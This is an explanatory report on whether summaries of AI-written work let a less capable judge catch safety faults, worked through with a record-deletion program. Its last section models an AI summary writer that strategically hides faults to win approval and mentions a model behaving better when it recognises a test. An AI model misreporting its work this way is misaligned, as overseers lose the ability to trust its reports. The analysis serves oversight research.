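# What Summaries of AI Solutions Can Tell a Weaker Evaluator About Safety

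## Why evaluators read summaries, and what they need from them

AI systems now deliver work that the people responsible for it never read in full. In this report, a solution is any such piece of work, whether a program, a proof, a body of research or a completed series of actions on a computer. The judge is the person or model that decides whether to accept the solution, and has less ability, time or information than the system that produced it. A judge who cannot go through the whole solution usually relies on a summary, meaning any shorter account that the judge reads before the solution or instead of it. The writer is the person or model that produces the summary.

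The arrangement is already common where AI systems help to build other AI systems. Anthropic counts its model Claude as leading 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. By the company's definition, Claude leads work when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that this definition does not require the person to understand what they approve.

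### Too long, too hard, or both

An AI's output can be too long for even a capable evaluator to check. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code for a user. They found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the agents' output, and 55% found it difficult to review large changes or changes spread over several files. The respondents came from social media and a paid online panel, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents were introduced.

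Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce anything an expert couldn't understand. Part of their evidence comes from public code repositories, many of them run by prominent AI developers. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes that showed traces of AI use and to 46% for those that did not. This is roughly what one would expect if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Comments are a crude proxy for attention, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself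 barely look at raw code anymore".

A solution can also be too hard to evaluate, even if it is short. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers had difficulty spotting problems in code that looks plausible. Developers may not notice that they are failing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers had trouble telling correct AI-written work from incorrect but stayed confident in their verdicts. Difficulty also depends on who is judging. In the case study of AI-written software, an operator without formal training in software engineering used a coding agent to build a healthcare platform that she could not have built alone. She could not realistically have overseen the work by reading all the source code.

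A judge who lacks only time can check any given passage, so a pointer to the right one may be enough, but someone without the skill to check it may learn nothing from reading it and needs an explanation.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea of giving the judge a model's summary goes back at least to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). In reward modeling, a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model learns from that feedback what the person approves of, and the second model's output is used to train the agent. The method fails when the person cannot evaluate the outcome, for example because machine code is too technical, a corporate network is too complex, or a new gene in an ecosystem may take years to show its effects.

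Leike and colleagues proposed letting agents trained on easier tasks help a person judge harder ones. One of their examples is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Having a person read every novel would make the training very expensive, so helper agents summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarise how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. Researchers later tried judging from summaries with real books. The proposal requires the breakdown of the evaluation to be exhaustive, because the agent being trained may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent propose the breakdown and another criticise it for what it leaves out. They left open whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate from one generation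 of agents to the next.

Summarising is one form of what Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call rater assistance, in which an AI assistant helps a human judge by pointing out flaws or taking over part of the rating. One of the design problems they list is how to keep the human from relying on the assistant too much or too little.

### One program and two questions

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that deletes old customer records. The system delivers 5,000 lines of code and a one-sentence summary: "backs up the data, then deletes records older than seven years". But two faulty lines make the program also delete any record with a blank date, even if the customer signed up last month. Those lines might replace each blank date with 1 January 1900 so that a later comparison does not crash. This looks like ordinary careful programming, but it makes the program treat every undated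 record as more than a century old.

If the summary is true, the judge can use it to tell whether there is a backup step before deletion, without opening the code. This question is about the solution's intended structure, meaning the plan it should follow: its parts, their order and what each is for. The plan here has only two steps, however many lines of code they take, so a summary can state both in one sentence. Developers ask about structure when they check their agents' work. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) asks whether, in the finished work, the agent did "actually build what was in the plan instead of sneaking in extra work". Whether the agent added extra work is harder to tell from a summary, because a description of the plan may leave out those additions.

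The program does back up the data and delete records older than seven years, so the summary is accurate, but a judge can't tell from it whether the program also deletes newer records. A judge who concludes that newer records are safe is reading "deletes records older than seven years" as "deletes only records older than seven years."

The requirement that no newer record ever disappears is a safety property. The term comes from computer science and is narrower than the everyday word "safe": it means a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, state it formally. Treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states σ (if the program stops, its last state repeats for ever), and write σᵢ for the first i states of the run. A property P is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates P,

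$$\exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta : \;\; \sigma_i\beta \not\models P$$

where β ranges over all possible continuations. In words, any violation happens at some identifiable point, and nothing that comes afterwards can undo it. Restoring the customer's record from the backup would repair the data, but the program would still have deleted a newer record.

Alpern and Schneider contrast this with a liveness property, a requirement that some good thing eventually happens, such as "the program eventually deletes every record older than seven years". An unfinished run can't violate it, because the program might still delete the remaining records. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The company wants a program that deletes the old records and no others. The summary covers the liveness part, deleting the old records, but the program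 violates the safety part by deleting others.

A summary may say that a program has a backup step before deletion. This describes the plan, but it doesn't establish the safety property that the program never deletes a record it has not yet backed up, which could fail if the backup disk is full. Because the two claims sound alike, a judge who has confirmed the first may believe that the second is also true.

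The judge can't settle the matter just by running the program and looking at the result either, because a trial on a thousand complete records would go perfectly. If the AI system also wrote the trial, the judge has to worry about the trial itself. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues of tests in general that when the same system produces the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check them as well. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that agents sometimes reach the right output for the wrong reasons, so users need to review how an agent worked as well as what it produced.

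### Who writes the summary

Having the system that wrote the solution also write the summary takes the least extra work, and that system is often the best informed. If it noticed the blank dates, it can mention them without having to search for them. But a system that overlooked this consequence while writing the code will probably overlook it again while describing the code. The system may also benefit if the solution is approved. Summaries that agents write about their own work, or self-reports, are common enough that researchers have studied them in the field.

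An independent model doesn't have the author's stake in the finished program, but it has to work out from the code what the author could have reported. It also may not be very independent. Bodkin and colleagues quote another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as saying that staff now have little choice but to let a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first has produced. The second copy reads the work afresh, but it may well have the same blind spots. In their 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues also allowed that the author and its helpers might be copies of one agent.

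A tool with fixed rules has no stake in the evaluation and makes no judgments. The most familiar is the diff, a mechanical listing of the lines that a change adds and removes. Wu and colleagues found that 56% of the developers they surveyed inspect diffs when they review agents' code. A diff lists every changed line accurately but doesn't separate important lines from trivial ones. For a brand-new program it is also no shorter than the program, because all 5,000 lines count as added. The company could use a more selective tool, such as one that prints every delete command with its condition. That list would be short and accurate, but the program might still look safe, because the command would read "delete where the date is more than seven years ago" and the blank dates would have been given their false value elsewhere in the code.

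### What the judge does with it

An evaluator relies most on the summary's writer when deciding from the summary alone. In the example, the judge approves the program, which then deletes the undated records.

A judge can also use the summary to decide where to look. A judge who has time to read 500 of the 5,000 lines and picks a block at random has about a one in ten chance of reading the faulty pair. With a summary that locates the 200 lines that determine what gets deleted, the judge would read the faulty pair every time, even if the summary gave no hint that anything was wrong there. The judge might still not recognise the fault, given how many developers struggle with plausible-looking code. A summary can leave out a good deal and still be useful in this way, as long as it does not direct the judge away from the part that matters.

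Finally, the judge may read the full work and use the summary to help understand it. Bodkin and colleagues include this use in their proposal for audits in which outsiders question a research team to find out whether its members understand what their AI systems have built. No laboratory has yet tried the proposal. Auditors may use AI to navigate the work and learn about it, but they must be able to justify their opinions from their own understanding. Team members may use AI during the meeting to navigate and display the work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Mistakes in a summary do less harm when the judge also reads the source, but reading the source takes up the time that the summary was meant to save.

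### Four ways a summary fails

The one-sentence summary in the example fails because it omits a fact that matters to the judgement. A reader can't tell from the summary that anything is missing, because it would read the same if the program were sound.

If the writer had added "skips records with no date", that would have been a fabrication, meaning a false statement about the solution. A fabrication need not be a deliberate lie. *Looks Fine to Me* traces failures in real use to mismatches between what developers intend and what agents interpret, implement or report, and a writer can fabricate by describing the program it set out to build rather than the one it built. The judge can at least check a definite claim like this against the code, and a test on one record with an empty date field would show that it is false.

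A vague summary makes no claim that a judge can easily test. "Safely cleans up outdated records" is hard to call false because "safely" and "outdated" are undefined, so a judge could accept it for both the faulty program and a correct one.

A summary can also describe a fault accurately in wording that one judge can use and another cannot. "Null timestamps coalesce to a 1900 sentinel before the retention predicate" is a true and specific description of a fault. A database engineer who read it would stop the release, but the manager who has to sign off on the program may well miss the problem. Wang and colleagues note that experienced developers like to inspect the details of an implementation, while novices may rely on explanations in plain language.

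Wang and colleagues also suggest a remedy for a case much like the example. An agent that builds a data pipeline might hand over a short file on the key steps, such as how it treated missing values. An honest file would have exposed the blank dates, because missing values are a well-known hazard and someone had thought to list them. Leike and colleagues require the breakdown of the whole evaluation to be exhaustive, and the same requirement applies to this list. If the program instead deleted the newer of two records whenever a customer had opened a second account, the section on missing values would be complete and correct, and the judge would still approve the program.

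## Theory: which properties survive summarising

A judge can read the answer to a question from a summary only if every solution with that summary has the same answer. Write S(x) for the summary of a solution x, and let P be a yes-or-no property, such as "makes a backup before deleting anything". The summary preserves P exactly when

$$S(x) = S(x') \;\Rightarrow\; P(x) = P(x')$$

for every pair of solutions x and x′ that the AI system might have delivered. If two solutions share a summary and only one of them has the property, no amount of skill will let the judge tell from the summary which one the system delivered. If no such pair exists, the judge could in principle look up the right answer in a list of all possible summaries.

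The summary "Backs up the data, then deletes records older than seven years" is true of both the record-deletion program and a corrected version that leaves undated records alone, so it doesn't preserve the safety property that the program never deletes a newer record. It does preserve the backup step, as long as the writer never uses it for a program without that step.

The condition therefore depends on the writer's habits as well as on the text. If the writer always added a warning when a program deletes undated records, the judge could infer from the same sentence without a warning that those records are safe, but only if the judge knew that the writer would have reported the deletion.

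Even a one-word summary, "safe" or "unsafe", preserves the safety property if the writer always gets it right. Preserving more properties takes more room, because m properties that can occur in any combination need 2^m different summaries, or at least m bits. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions still fit on half a page, and choosing the questions is harder than fitting in the answers.

### How often the best judge is wrong

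Many summaries fall short of settling a question but still shift the odds. The lowest error rate that any judge can reach from the summary alone is

$$\varepsilon^* = \sum_s \min\big(\Pr(P\ \text{true},\, s),\ \Pr(P\ \text{false},\, s)\big)$$

where Pr(P true, s) is the probability that a solution has the property and receives the summary s. The judge has to give one answer for each summary and is wrong whenever the truth is the other one, so the best policy is to pick the likelier answer and accept the smaller probability as error.

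Suppose that 10 out of every 100 programs the company might receive delete undated records, and that a terse writer summarises all 100 with the same sentence. The formula gives min(0.90, 0.10) = 0.10. The best judge approves everything and is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a judge who knows the failure rate but never sees a summary. Now suppose a careful writer reports the fault in six of the ten faulty programs and never reports one that isn't there. The judge rejects those six, approves the other 94 and is wrong about four of them, an error rate of 4%.

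The formula treats a wrong approval and a wrong rejection as equally bad. Suppose instead that losing customers' records is 20 times as bad as sending back a sound program, which counts as 1 unit of harm. A judge with the terse summary should then reject everything, because approving does 0.10 × 20 = 2 units of harm, averaged over all 100 programs, and rejecting does 0.90. With the careful writer's summary, the judge should approve the 94 programs without a warning, because approving them does 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 units of harm on the same average, slightly less than the 0.90 from rejecting them. If the writer had caught five faults instead of six, approving would do 1.0 units of harm and the judge should still reject everything.

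These calculations assume that the judge knows how often the writer misses a fault. Most judges would have to guess, and a writer who wants the program approved may miss more faults than the judge expects.

Working harder on the summary doesn't help beyond a certain point. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state the classical result, the data-processing inequality:

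$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

Here X is the data, t is any way of processing it, Y is what we want to know, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A 10% chance of a fault amounts to 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The full program removes all of it, the terse summary removes none, and the careful summary removes 0.23 bits. If a second model translates, scores or rewrites the careful summary, its output can't remove more than 0.23 bits.

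The inequality applies only to people and models that work from the summary alone. Anyone who reopens the code can recover what the summary lost, so a judge may learn more by asking someone who has the code what happens to a record with no date than by rereading the summary. The summary may also include facts its author knows that aren't in the 5,000 lines of code, for instance that the customer table contains 3,000 blank dates.

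### Descriptions that cover every behaviour

Abstract interpretation, a method Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, summarises programs in a way that does support firm conclusions about safety. An analysis tool goes through the program without running it and replaces exact values with a simpler description that is certain to include every value that could occur. One of the simplest descriptions is an interval, which records only the lowest and highest possible values.

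Suppose that stored sign-up years run from 1990 to 2026, the current year is 2026, and the program replaces a blank date with 1900, as the faulty program does.

| Step in the program | What the analysis records |
|---|---|
| The record has a date | year lies in [1990, 2026] |
| The record has no date, so the program sets the year to 1900 | year lies in [1900, 1900] |
| The two branches meet | year lies in [1900, 2026] |
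| age = 2026 − year | age lies in [0, 126] |

Detail disappears where the branches meet, because the smallest interval that covers both also includes the years from 1901 to 1989, which never occur.

Loops need extra handling because following every iteration can take thousands of rounds. If a loop over 5,000 records adds one to a counter each time, the counter's range grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on. When the upper end keeps growing, the analysis replaces it with infinity, a step called widening. It then uses the loop's stopping condition to bring the upper end back to 5,000.

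The tool has now proved, for every possible record, that the computed age is between 0 and 126. If a later line stores ages in a table with room for values up to 150, the tool can guarantee that no record will overrun it. But if another line divides by age − 50, the tool warns of a division by zero, because the interval [0, 126] contains 50. The division is actually harmless, since the only ages that can occur are 0 to 36 and 126.

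*Abstract Interpretation*, an overview on Patrick Cousot's website, attributes such false alarms to abstractions that are too coarse for the question. No tool can avoid them for all programs, because no algorithm can decide every question of this kind correctly. But engineers have built tools that raise few or no false alarms for particular families of programs and properties, and industry uses them. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) gives the example of Astrée, which automatically proves that millions of lines of safety-critical code have no runtime errors.

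The same method could expose the blank dates. The analyst would have to add the customer's actual sign-up year to the model and require that the program never delete anyone who joined in the last seven years. For an undated record, the actual year could be anything from 1990 to 2026, so the tool couldn't rule out a recent customer and would raise an alarm. The alarm would be correct, but the judge would have to investigate it to know that, as with the division. If the analyst instead required only that the program never delete a record whose stored year is recent, the faulty program would pass, because an undated record's stored year is 1900 by then.

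### Descriptions of behaviour that certainly happens

A test report is the opposite kind of summary. It covers only some of what the program can do, but everything in it happened. One failed test on an undated record therefore proves that the program is faulty, while a thousand passed tests prove nothing about untested cases. O'Hearn (2020) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

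O'Hearn's incorrectness logic is a system for proving that a program can reach a given bad state. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) applies the idea to bug reports from language models. So many of these reports are false that some popular open-source projects, including the data-transfer tool curl, have announced the end of their bug bounties. *Mizzle* requires the model to submit a proof with each report, and a proof checker verifies the proof.

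Their main example shows why a test may not be enough. Two parts of a program run at the same time and share a stack, a list where items are added and removed at the top. Each part adds one item and then removes one, so neither should ever find the stack empty. But if both read the empty stack before either adds an item, a faulty line lets the later addition overwrite the earlier one. The stack then holds one item instead of two, so the second part to remove an item finds it empty. On an ordinary eight-core computer, the failure often took more than a thousand runs to appear. A proof sets out the exact order of steps that leads to the failure, and it is valid however rare that order is.

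Moine and colleagues planted bugs, which a language-model agent certified for less than a dollar each on average. The agent also found and certified two previously unknown bugs in a published library. The method covers a large part of one programming language, OCaml 5, but can't certify bugs that arise when a processor reorders memory operations. It is complete within its model, meaning that a proof exists for every real bug. The agent may still fail to find the proof, so a judge who receives no certified bugs can't conclude that the code has no bugs.

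Let B be the set of things the program can do and D the set of things the summary describes. The program is safe if B ⊆ D and nothing in D is bad, and it is faulty if D ⊆ B and something in D is bad. An ordinary prose summary guarantees neither inclusion. For example, "Backs up the data, then deletes records older than seven years" leaves out the deletion of undated records. It may also describe a backup that doesn't happen, since the backup could fail when the disk is full.

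"Deletes nothing except records older than seven years" has the right form for a safety claim because it covers everything the program might delete, although it is false for the faulty program. A judge can ask how the writer checked it. Reading the deletion command would be much weaker evidence than using a tool to check every path to that command.

### Properties that compare several runs

A safety property, as Alpern and Schneider define it, lets one judge each run of a program separately, but some important requirements depend on the whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties. One example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. Whether a run is acceptable depends on whether the system also has another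 run, without the secret commands, that looks the same to the low-clearance users.

Suppose all staff can read the deletion program's log, and the log must not reveal whether any customers are under investigation for fraud. One log reads "deleted 412 records". This line is harmless on its own, but if the program would have written 409 for the same data without the investigations, the number reveals information about them. A summary can describe every run accurately and still leave the judge unable to detect the leak, unless it presents two runs side by side that differ only in whether there are investigations.

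The rule that a program is acceptable if an acceptable description covers all its behaviour also fails for some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An observer might see either digit whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs don't depend on it. A program that always outputs the secret bit fits this description, and the description satisfies the secrecy policy, yet the program leaks the secret every time. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the rule still holds for some hyperproperties, including those where a finite set of partial runs is enough to reveal any violation. A judge needs to know whether the rule holds for a particular secrecy requirement before relying on it.

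Averages raise a similar difficulty. The requirement "the mean response time over all runs is less than one second" applies to the system as a whole, while "the mean response time in each run is less than one second" applies to every run separately. An evaluator can check the first requirement from a summary that reports the overall mean, but not the second, because the overall mean can be below one second even if a few runs are very slow.

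### Why rare faults escape

A judge who reads part of a solution at random learns its structure quickly and its rare faults slowly. Suppose the judge reads n of the 5,000 lines, chosen at random, and two lines are faulty. The chance of reading at least one of the two is

$$1 - \frac{(5000-n)(4999-n)}{5000 \times 4999}$$

The fault is in one place, so a random sample of 100 lines has about a 4% chance of including any of it. A 95% chance requires 3,882 lines, about 78% of the program. By contrast, the plan leaves traces all over the program. If the backup step takes up 1,000 lines, a random sample of 100 will contain about 20 of them and will almost always contain at least one.

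Faults that repeat are easier to catch. If the AI system had made the same mistake on 50 lines, the random sample of 100 lines would include at least one of them about 64% of the time. These figures are the chances of reading a faulty line, not of recognising the fault.

The same arithmetic applies to trial runs. If one record in 1,000 has no date, a trial on 1,000 randomly chosen records will contain no undated record about 37% of the time. A trial needs about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of including one. Even if no failures occur in a trial of that size, the failure rate could still be close to one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 wrongly deleted records in a database of a million customers.

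A writer can leave a rare fault out of a summary even after reading every line. Two faulty lines are 0.04% of the program. If a 500-word summary gave each part of the code space in proportion to its length, those lines would get a fifth of a word. To mention them, the writer has to give them more space than that, which requires recognising that they matter.

### Consistent summaries that say little

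Checking that a summary agrees with the solution doesn't show how much of the solution it keeps. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) gives a small numerical example. A structural causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each one depends on others. The variables in the paper's detailed model are environmental stress, smoking and lung cancer. A simpler version drops stress.

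Consistency is tested with interventions. One can force everyone in the detailed model to smoke and then translate the result into the simpler model, or translate first and then force everyone to smoke. If both orders always give the same answer, the abstraction error is zero. The error is zero in this example, which uses invented numbers, because both models give a 62% chance of cancer for people made to smoke and 12% for people made not to.

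To measure what the simpler model loses, Zennaro and colleagues rebuild the detailed model's probabilities from it, dividing probability evenly wherever the simpler model doesn't determine the split. They compute the distance between the rebuilt probabilities and the original ones, which is 0 if the two match. Here the loss is about 0.44, largely because 24% of people smoke in the detailed model and 80% in the simpler one. The consistency test ignores this difference because it only compares what happens after someone sets who smokes. A doctor inferring smoking from cancer would notice the difference, since for a patient without cancer the detailed model gives a 12% chance of smoking and the simpler model gives 63%.

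The most extreme abstraction collapses the entire model to a single point, which is like summarising the deletion program as "this is a program". Its abstraction error is zero, because nothing is left to be inconsistent, and its information loss is about 0.37.

The single point has a lower loss than the two-variable model, even though it contains no detail, because spreading probability evenly over every combination happens to come closer to the truth than using the wrong smoking rate. A judge may also be better off with no figure than with a misleading one. Correct detail does help, since correcting the smoking rate in the two-variable model lowers the loss to 0.24 and keeps the error at zero.

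Zennaro and colleagues call their measure of loss tentative. A low total loss would not reassure a judge, because the way the program handles blank dates may be a tiny part of its behaviour and still cause all of the harm. The researchers note that one could give more weight to losses in the important parts of a model. For a safety review, someone would have to decide beforehand which parts are important.

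### Why a summary can help although it adds nothing

The data-processing inequality implies that a summary can't contain more information about a program than the program does. But a manager who can't read code learns more from a page of clear prose than from 5,000 lines of code. Xu and colleagues explain this with a measure of information that depends on the reader.

Their example is an encrypted message. In the classical sense it contains everything that the original text contains, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is almost worthless, and decrypting it makes the information available. To express this, Xu and colleagues define 𝒱 as the set of prediction methods that a given reader is able to use. The reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is

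$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

where f[x](y) is the probability that method f gives to the true answer y after seeing x. The formula takes the best method within the reader's reach and computes its average penalty, which is large when the method gave the truth a low probability. The usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers the penalty:

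$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible method, this becomes ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds again. For a limited reader it can fail.

The manager can get about 0 bits of usable information from the source code on whether the program deletes undated records, and up to 0.23 bits from the careful writer's summary. An expert with unlimited time can get all 0.47 bits from the code. Replacing the code with the summary therefore helps the manager but leaves the expert with about half the information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a further quantity, the usable information that one source adds beyond another, which suits judges who already have some evidence. For example, a summary that only repeats test results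 the manager has already seen adds nothing.

Usable information is an average, so a summary that helps on average can still do harm in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the value for a single case can be negative, meaning the reader would have done better to ignore the input. This happens with the four faulty programs that the careful writer missed. Before reading the summary, the judge gives each program a 10% chance of being faulty. A summary without a warning lowers this to 4.3%, since four of the 94 programs that get no warning are faulty. For those four, the judge moves away from the truth and loses about 1.2 bits each. The gains on the other 96 programs outweigh these losses, but the four missed programs destroy records.

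The definition also assumes that the reader uses the summary as well as possible. A judge who treats the absence of a warning as proof of safety assigns the fault a probability of zero, so the penalty on the four missed programs is infinite.

Researchers can estimate the measure from examples. Xu and colleagues prove that, for readers with a simple enough set of methods, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. A company could give a judge programs with known faults, some with summaries and some without, and compare how much probability the judge puts on the right answer. The company would need very many programs to learn much about a fault that appears in one in 1,000.

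### Saying less in order to be right

A writer who is unsure of a detail can leave it out, state it anyway or replace it with something less specific. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a method for automating the last option, called selective abstraction. A language model writes an answer, splits it into single claims and estimates its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, such as a month and year in place of an exact date of birth. It keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and joins the resulting claims into a new text.

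The method trades risk against coverage. Risk is the share of claims for which an automated checker finds no support in Wikipedia, and coverage is the share of the original information that remains. To measure the information in a claim c, Goren and colleagues compare the number of things it could be true of, |ℰ_c|, with the number of things of the same type, |ℰ|:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log |\mathcal{E}|}$$

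Of the about 12.4 million people in the database, 20,313 were born in London, so the claim "born in London" has a value of 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and has a value of 0.28.

The experiments covered five language models and two sets of questions that call for long factual answers. Selective abstraction, which makes doubtful claims vaguer, lowered the average risk across levels of coverage by 21% on one set and 13% on the other compared with deleting those claims. Compared with letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, it lowered the risk by only about 7% and 8%, and for one model on one set free rewriting was marginally better. The method also leaves in false claims when the model's confidence in them is high.

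The method would guard against fabrication in a summary of the deletion program. Suppose the writer is 60% sure that the program skips undated records and 97% sure that it handles them by a special rule. With a threshold of 90%, the summary would contain only the vaguer claim. That claim is true both of the faulty program, which changes blank dates to 1900, and of a correct one that skips undated records, so the summary would no longer mislead the judge but wouldn't settle whether the program is safe. A judge with access to the code would still learn from it that undated records get special treatment, and so have a good reason to look at those lines.

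The method offers less protection against omission. Risk counts only the claims in the text, so a summary that never mentions undated records can have a risk of zero. Coverage doesn't catch the omission either if the fact was also missing from the model's first draft, because coverage only compares the new text with that draft. It also gives more weight to unusual claims, whether or not they matter to the judge, so the name of an obscure software library might score higher than a warning about undated records. Goren and colleagues say that summarisation needs its own definitions of risk and coverage. For a safety review, those definitions would have to count a missing warning as an error, which the evaluator could do only for faults that someone had already found in the full solution.

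## Theory: when the writer wants the solution approved

In the calculations so far, the writer reported every fault it noticed. Suppose an AI system delivers 100 solutions, 30 of them safe and 70 unsafe. The judge approves any solution that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without summaries, the judge rejects everything and is right 70 times.

An honest writer that notices 60% of faults, like the careful writer in the deletion example, would warn about 42 of the 70 unsafe solutions and call the other 58 safe. The judge approves those 58 because more than half of them (30, or 52%) are safe. A writer that aims to mislead may know about all 70 unsafe solutions and choose which ones to report. A writer trained on the judge's approval needn't intend to deceive anyone, but its training reinforces any summary the judge approved, including false ones.

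### How far a biased writer can push a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how much a biased party can gain from a judge who knows about the bias. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants correct verdicts, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides in advance how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must report the outcome truthfully. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose. If we replace "guilty" with "safe" and "convict" with "approve", the same mathematics describes a writer who commits to a reporting rule.

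The writer reports every safe solution as safe, since a warning would only lose an approval. Let q be the share of unsafe solutions that it also reports as safe. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence after reading "safe" is

$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid \text{"safe"}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}$$

The judge approves as long as this probability is at least 0.5, which requires 0.3 + 0.7q ≤ 0.6, or q ≤ 3/7. The writer therefore picks q = 3/7. Out of 100 solutions, it reports 30 of the 70 unsafe ones as safe and admits that the other 40 are unsafe. The judge approves 60 solutions, although it knows that only 30 of the 100 are safe.

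The summaries don't help the judge. The 40 rejections and 30 of the 60 approvals are correct, which makes 70 right answers, the same as without summaries. The writer has lowered the judge's confidence in each approved solution to exactly 50%, where approving is no better than rejecting.

The judge's records would look much the same for the biased writer as for the honest one, since the biased writer hides three in seven faults (43%) and the honest writer misses 40%. If both became more capable, the honest writer would miss fewer faults, but the biased writer would still hide 43%.

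A stricter judge gets more honest reports. If the judge requires confidence t that a solution is safe, and a share p of solutions is safe, the writer can win approval for a share p/t. In the deletion example, a wrong approval was 20 times as bad as a wrong rejection, so the judge should require confidence of 20/21, or about 95%. The writer could then hide only 2.1% of unsafe solutions, and the judge would approve an average of 31.5 solutions out of 100, 1.5 of them unsafe.

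The 60% result depends on the writer keeping to its rule. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), the same prosecutor is not bound by a rule and can say anything after seeing the facts, so the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) notes that the judge also always acquits when the prosecutor is known to say "guilty" every time.

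Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of commitment include a school's grading policy and a rating agency's scoring procedure. A language model that writes thousands of summaries without further training comes fairly close to a committed writer, because its developer can measure how often it reports known faults and publish the result. But the published rate would mislead the judge if the model could recognise the test and reported faults more often during it than in ordinary use.

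Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would gain the sender more, so a writer can win approval for at most 60% of the solutions from a judge who knows the writer's rule and reasons correctly from it. If the judge simply believes the word "safe", the writer can win approval for all 100 solutions. Training on that judge's approval would push a writer towards calling every solution safe.

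*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes how a prosecutor might follow such a rule in ordinary language. The prosecutor lets clearly innocent defendants go, which earns the judge's trust, and presents ambiguous evidence selectively in other cases. An AI writer could do the same by admitting a crash that the judge would see anyway and leaving out the blank dates.

### When a judge can treat silence as bad news

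The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a much more hopeful result in 1981. In their models, the informed party cannot lie but can withhold information. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* concludes that buyers will expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

Suppose that checkable evidence puts each program's chance of being safe at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, with each figure equally common, and that the writer wants the judge to be as confident as possible. If the writer never showed any evidence, the judge would assume the average, 50%, so the writer does better by showing the evidence when the figure is 60% or 80%. But then the judge can infer that a program without evidence is at 20% or 40%, which average 30%, so the writer should show the evidence for the 40% programs too. That leaves only the 20% programs without evidence, and the judge, knowing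 this, assumes 20% whenever the writer shows none.

If the writer could prove that safe solutions were safe, it would do so for all 30 safe solutions among the 100. The judge would approve those 30 and reject the rest, making no mistakes.

The prosecutor did better because he could choose which investigation to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he would get the same 60% even if he could conceal results, provided that his statements were verifiable and the judge knew which investigation he had run. So a company that requires an AI system to disclose its test results also has to decide which tests the system runs. Otherwise, the system can avoid a bad result by never running the test that would produce it.

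The disclosure result also requires that false claims would be caught. Some claims about AI work meet this condition. A judge can run the program to see whether it makes a backup, and a proof checker can confirm a certified bug of the kind Moine and colleagues' agent produced. A bare statement that the program never deletes a newer record doesn't meet the condition.

The judge must also know what the writer could have disclosed. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has a lower lifetime cost, counting purchase price and fuel. A customer who has owned a furnace may ask about repairs, but a first-time buyer may not notice that the chart leaves them out. Likewise, a judge who has never thought about blank dates won't notice that the summary doesn't mention them.

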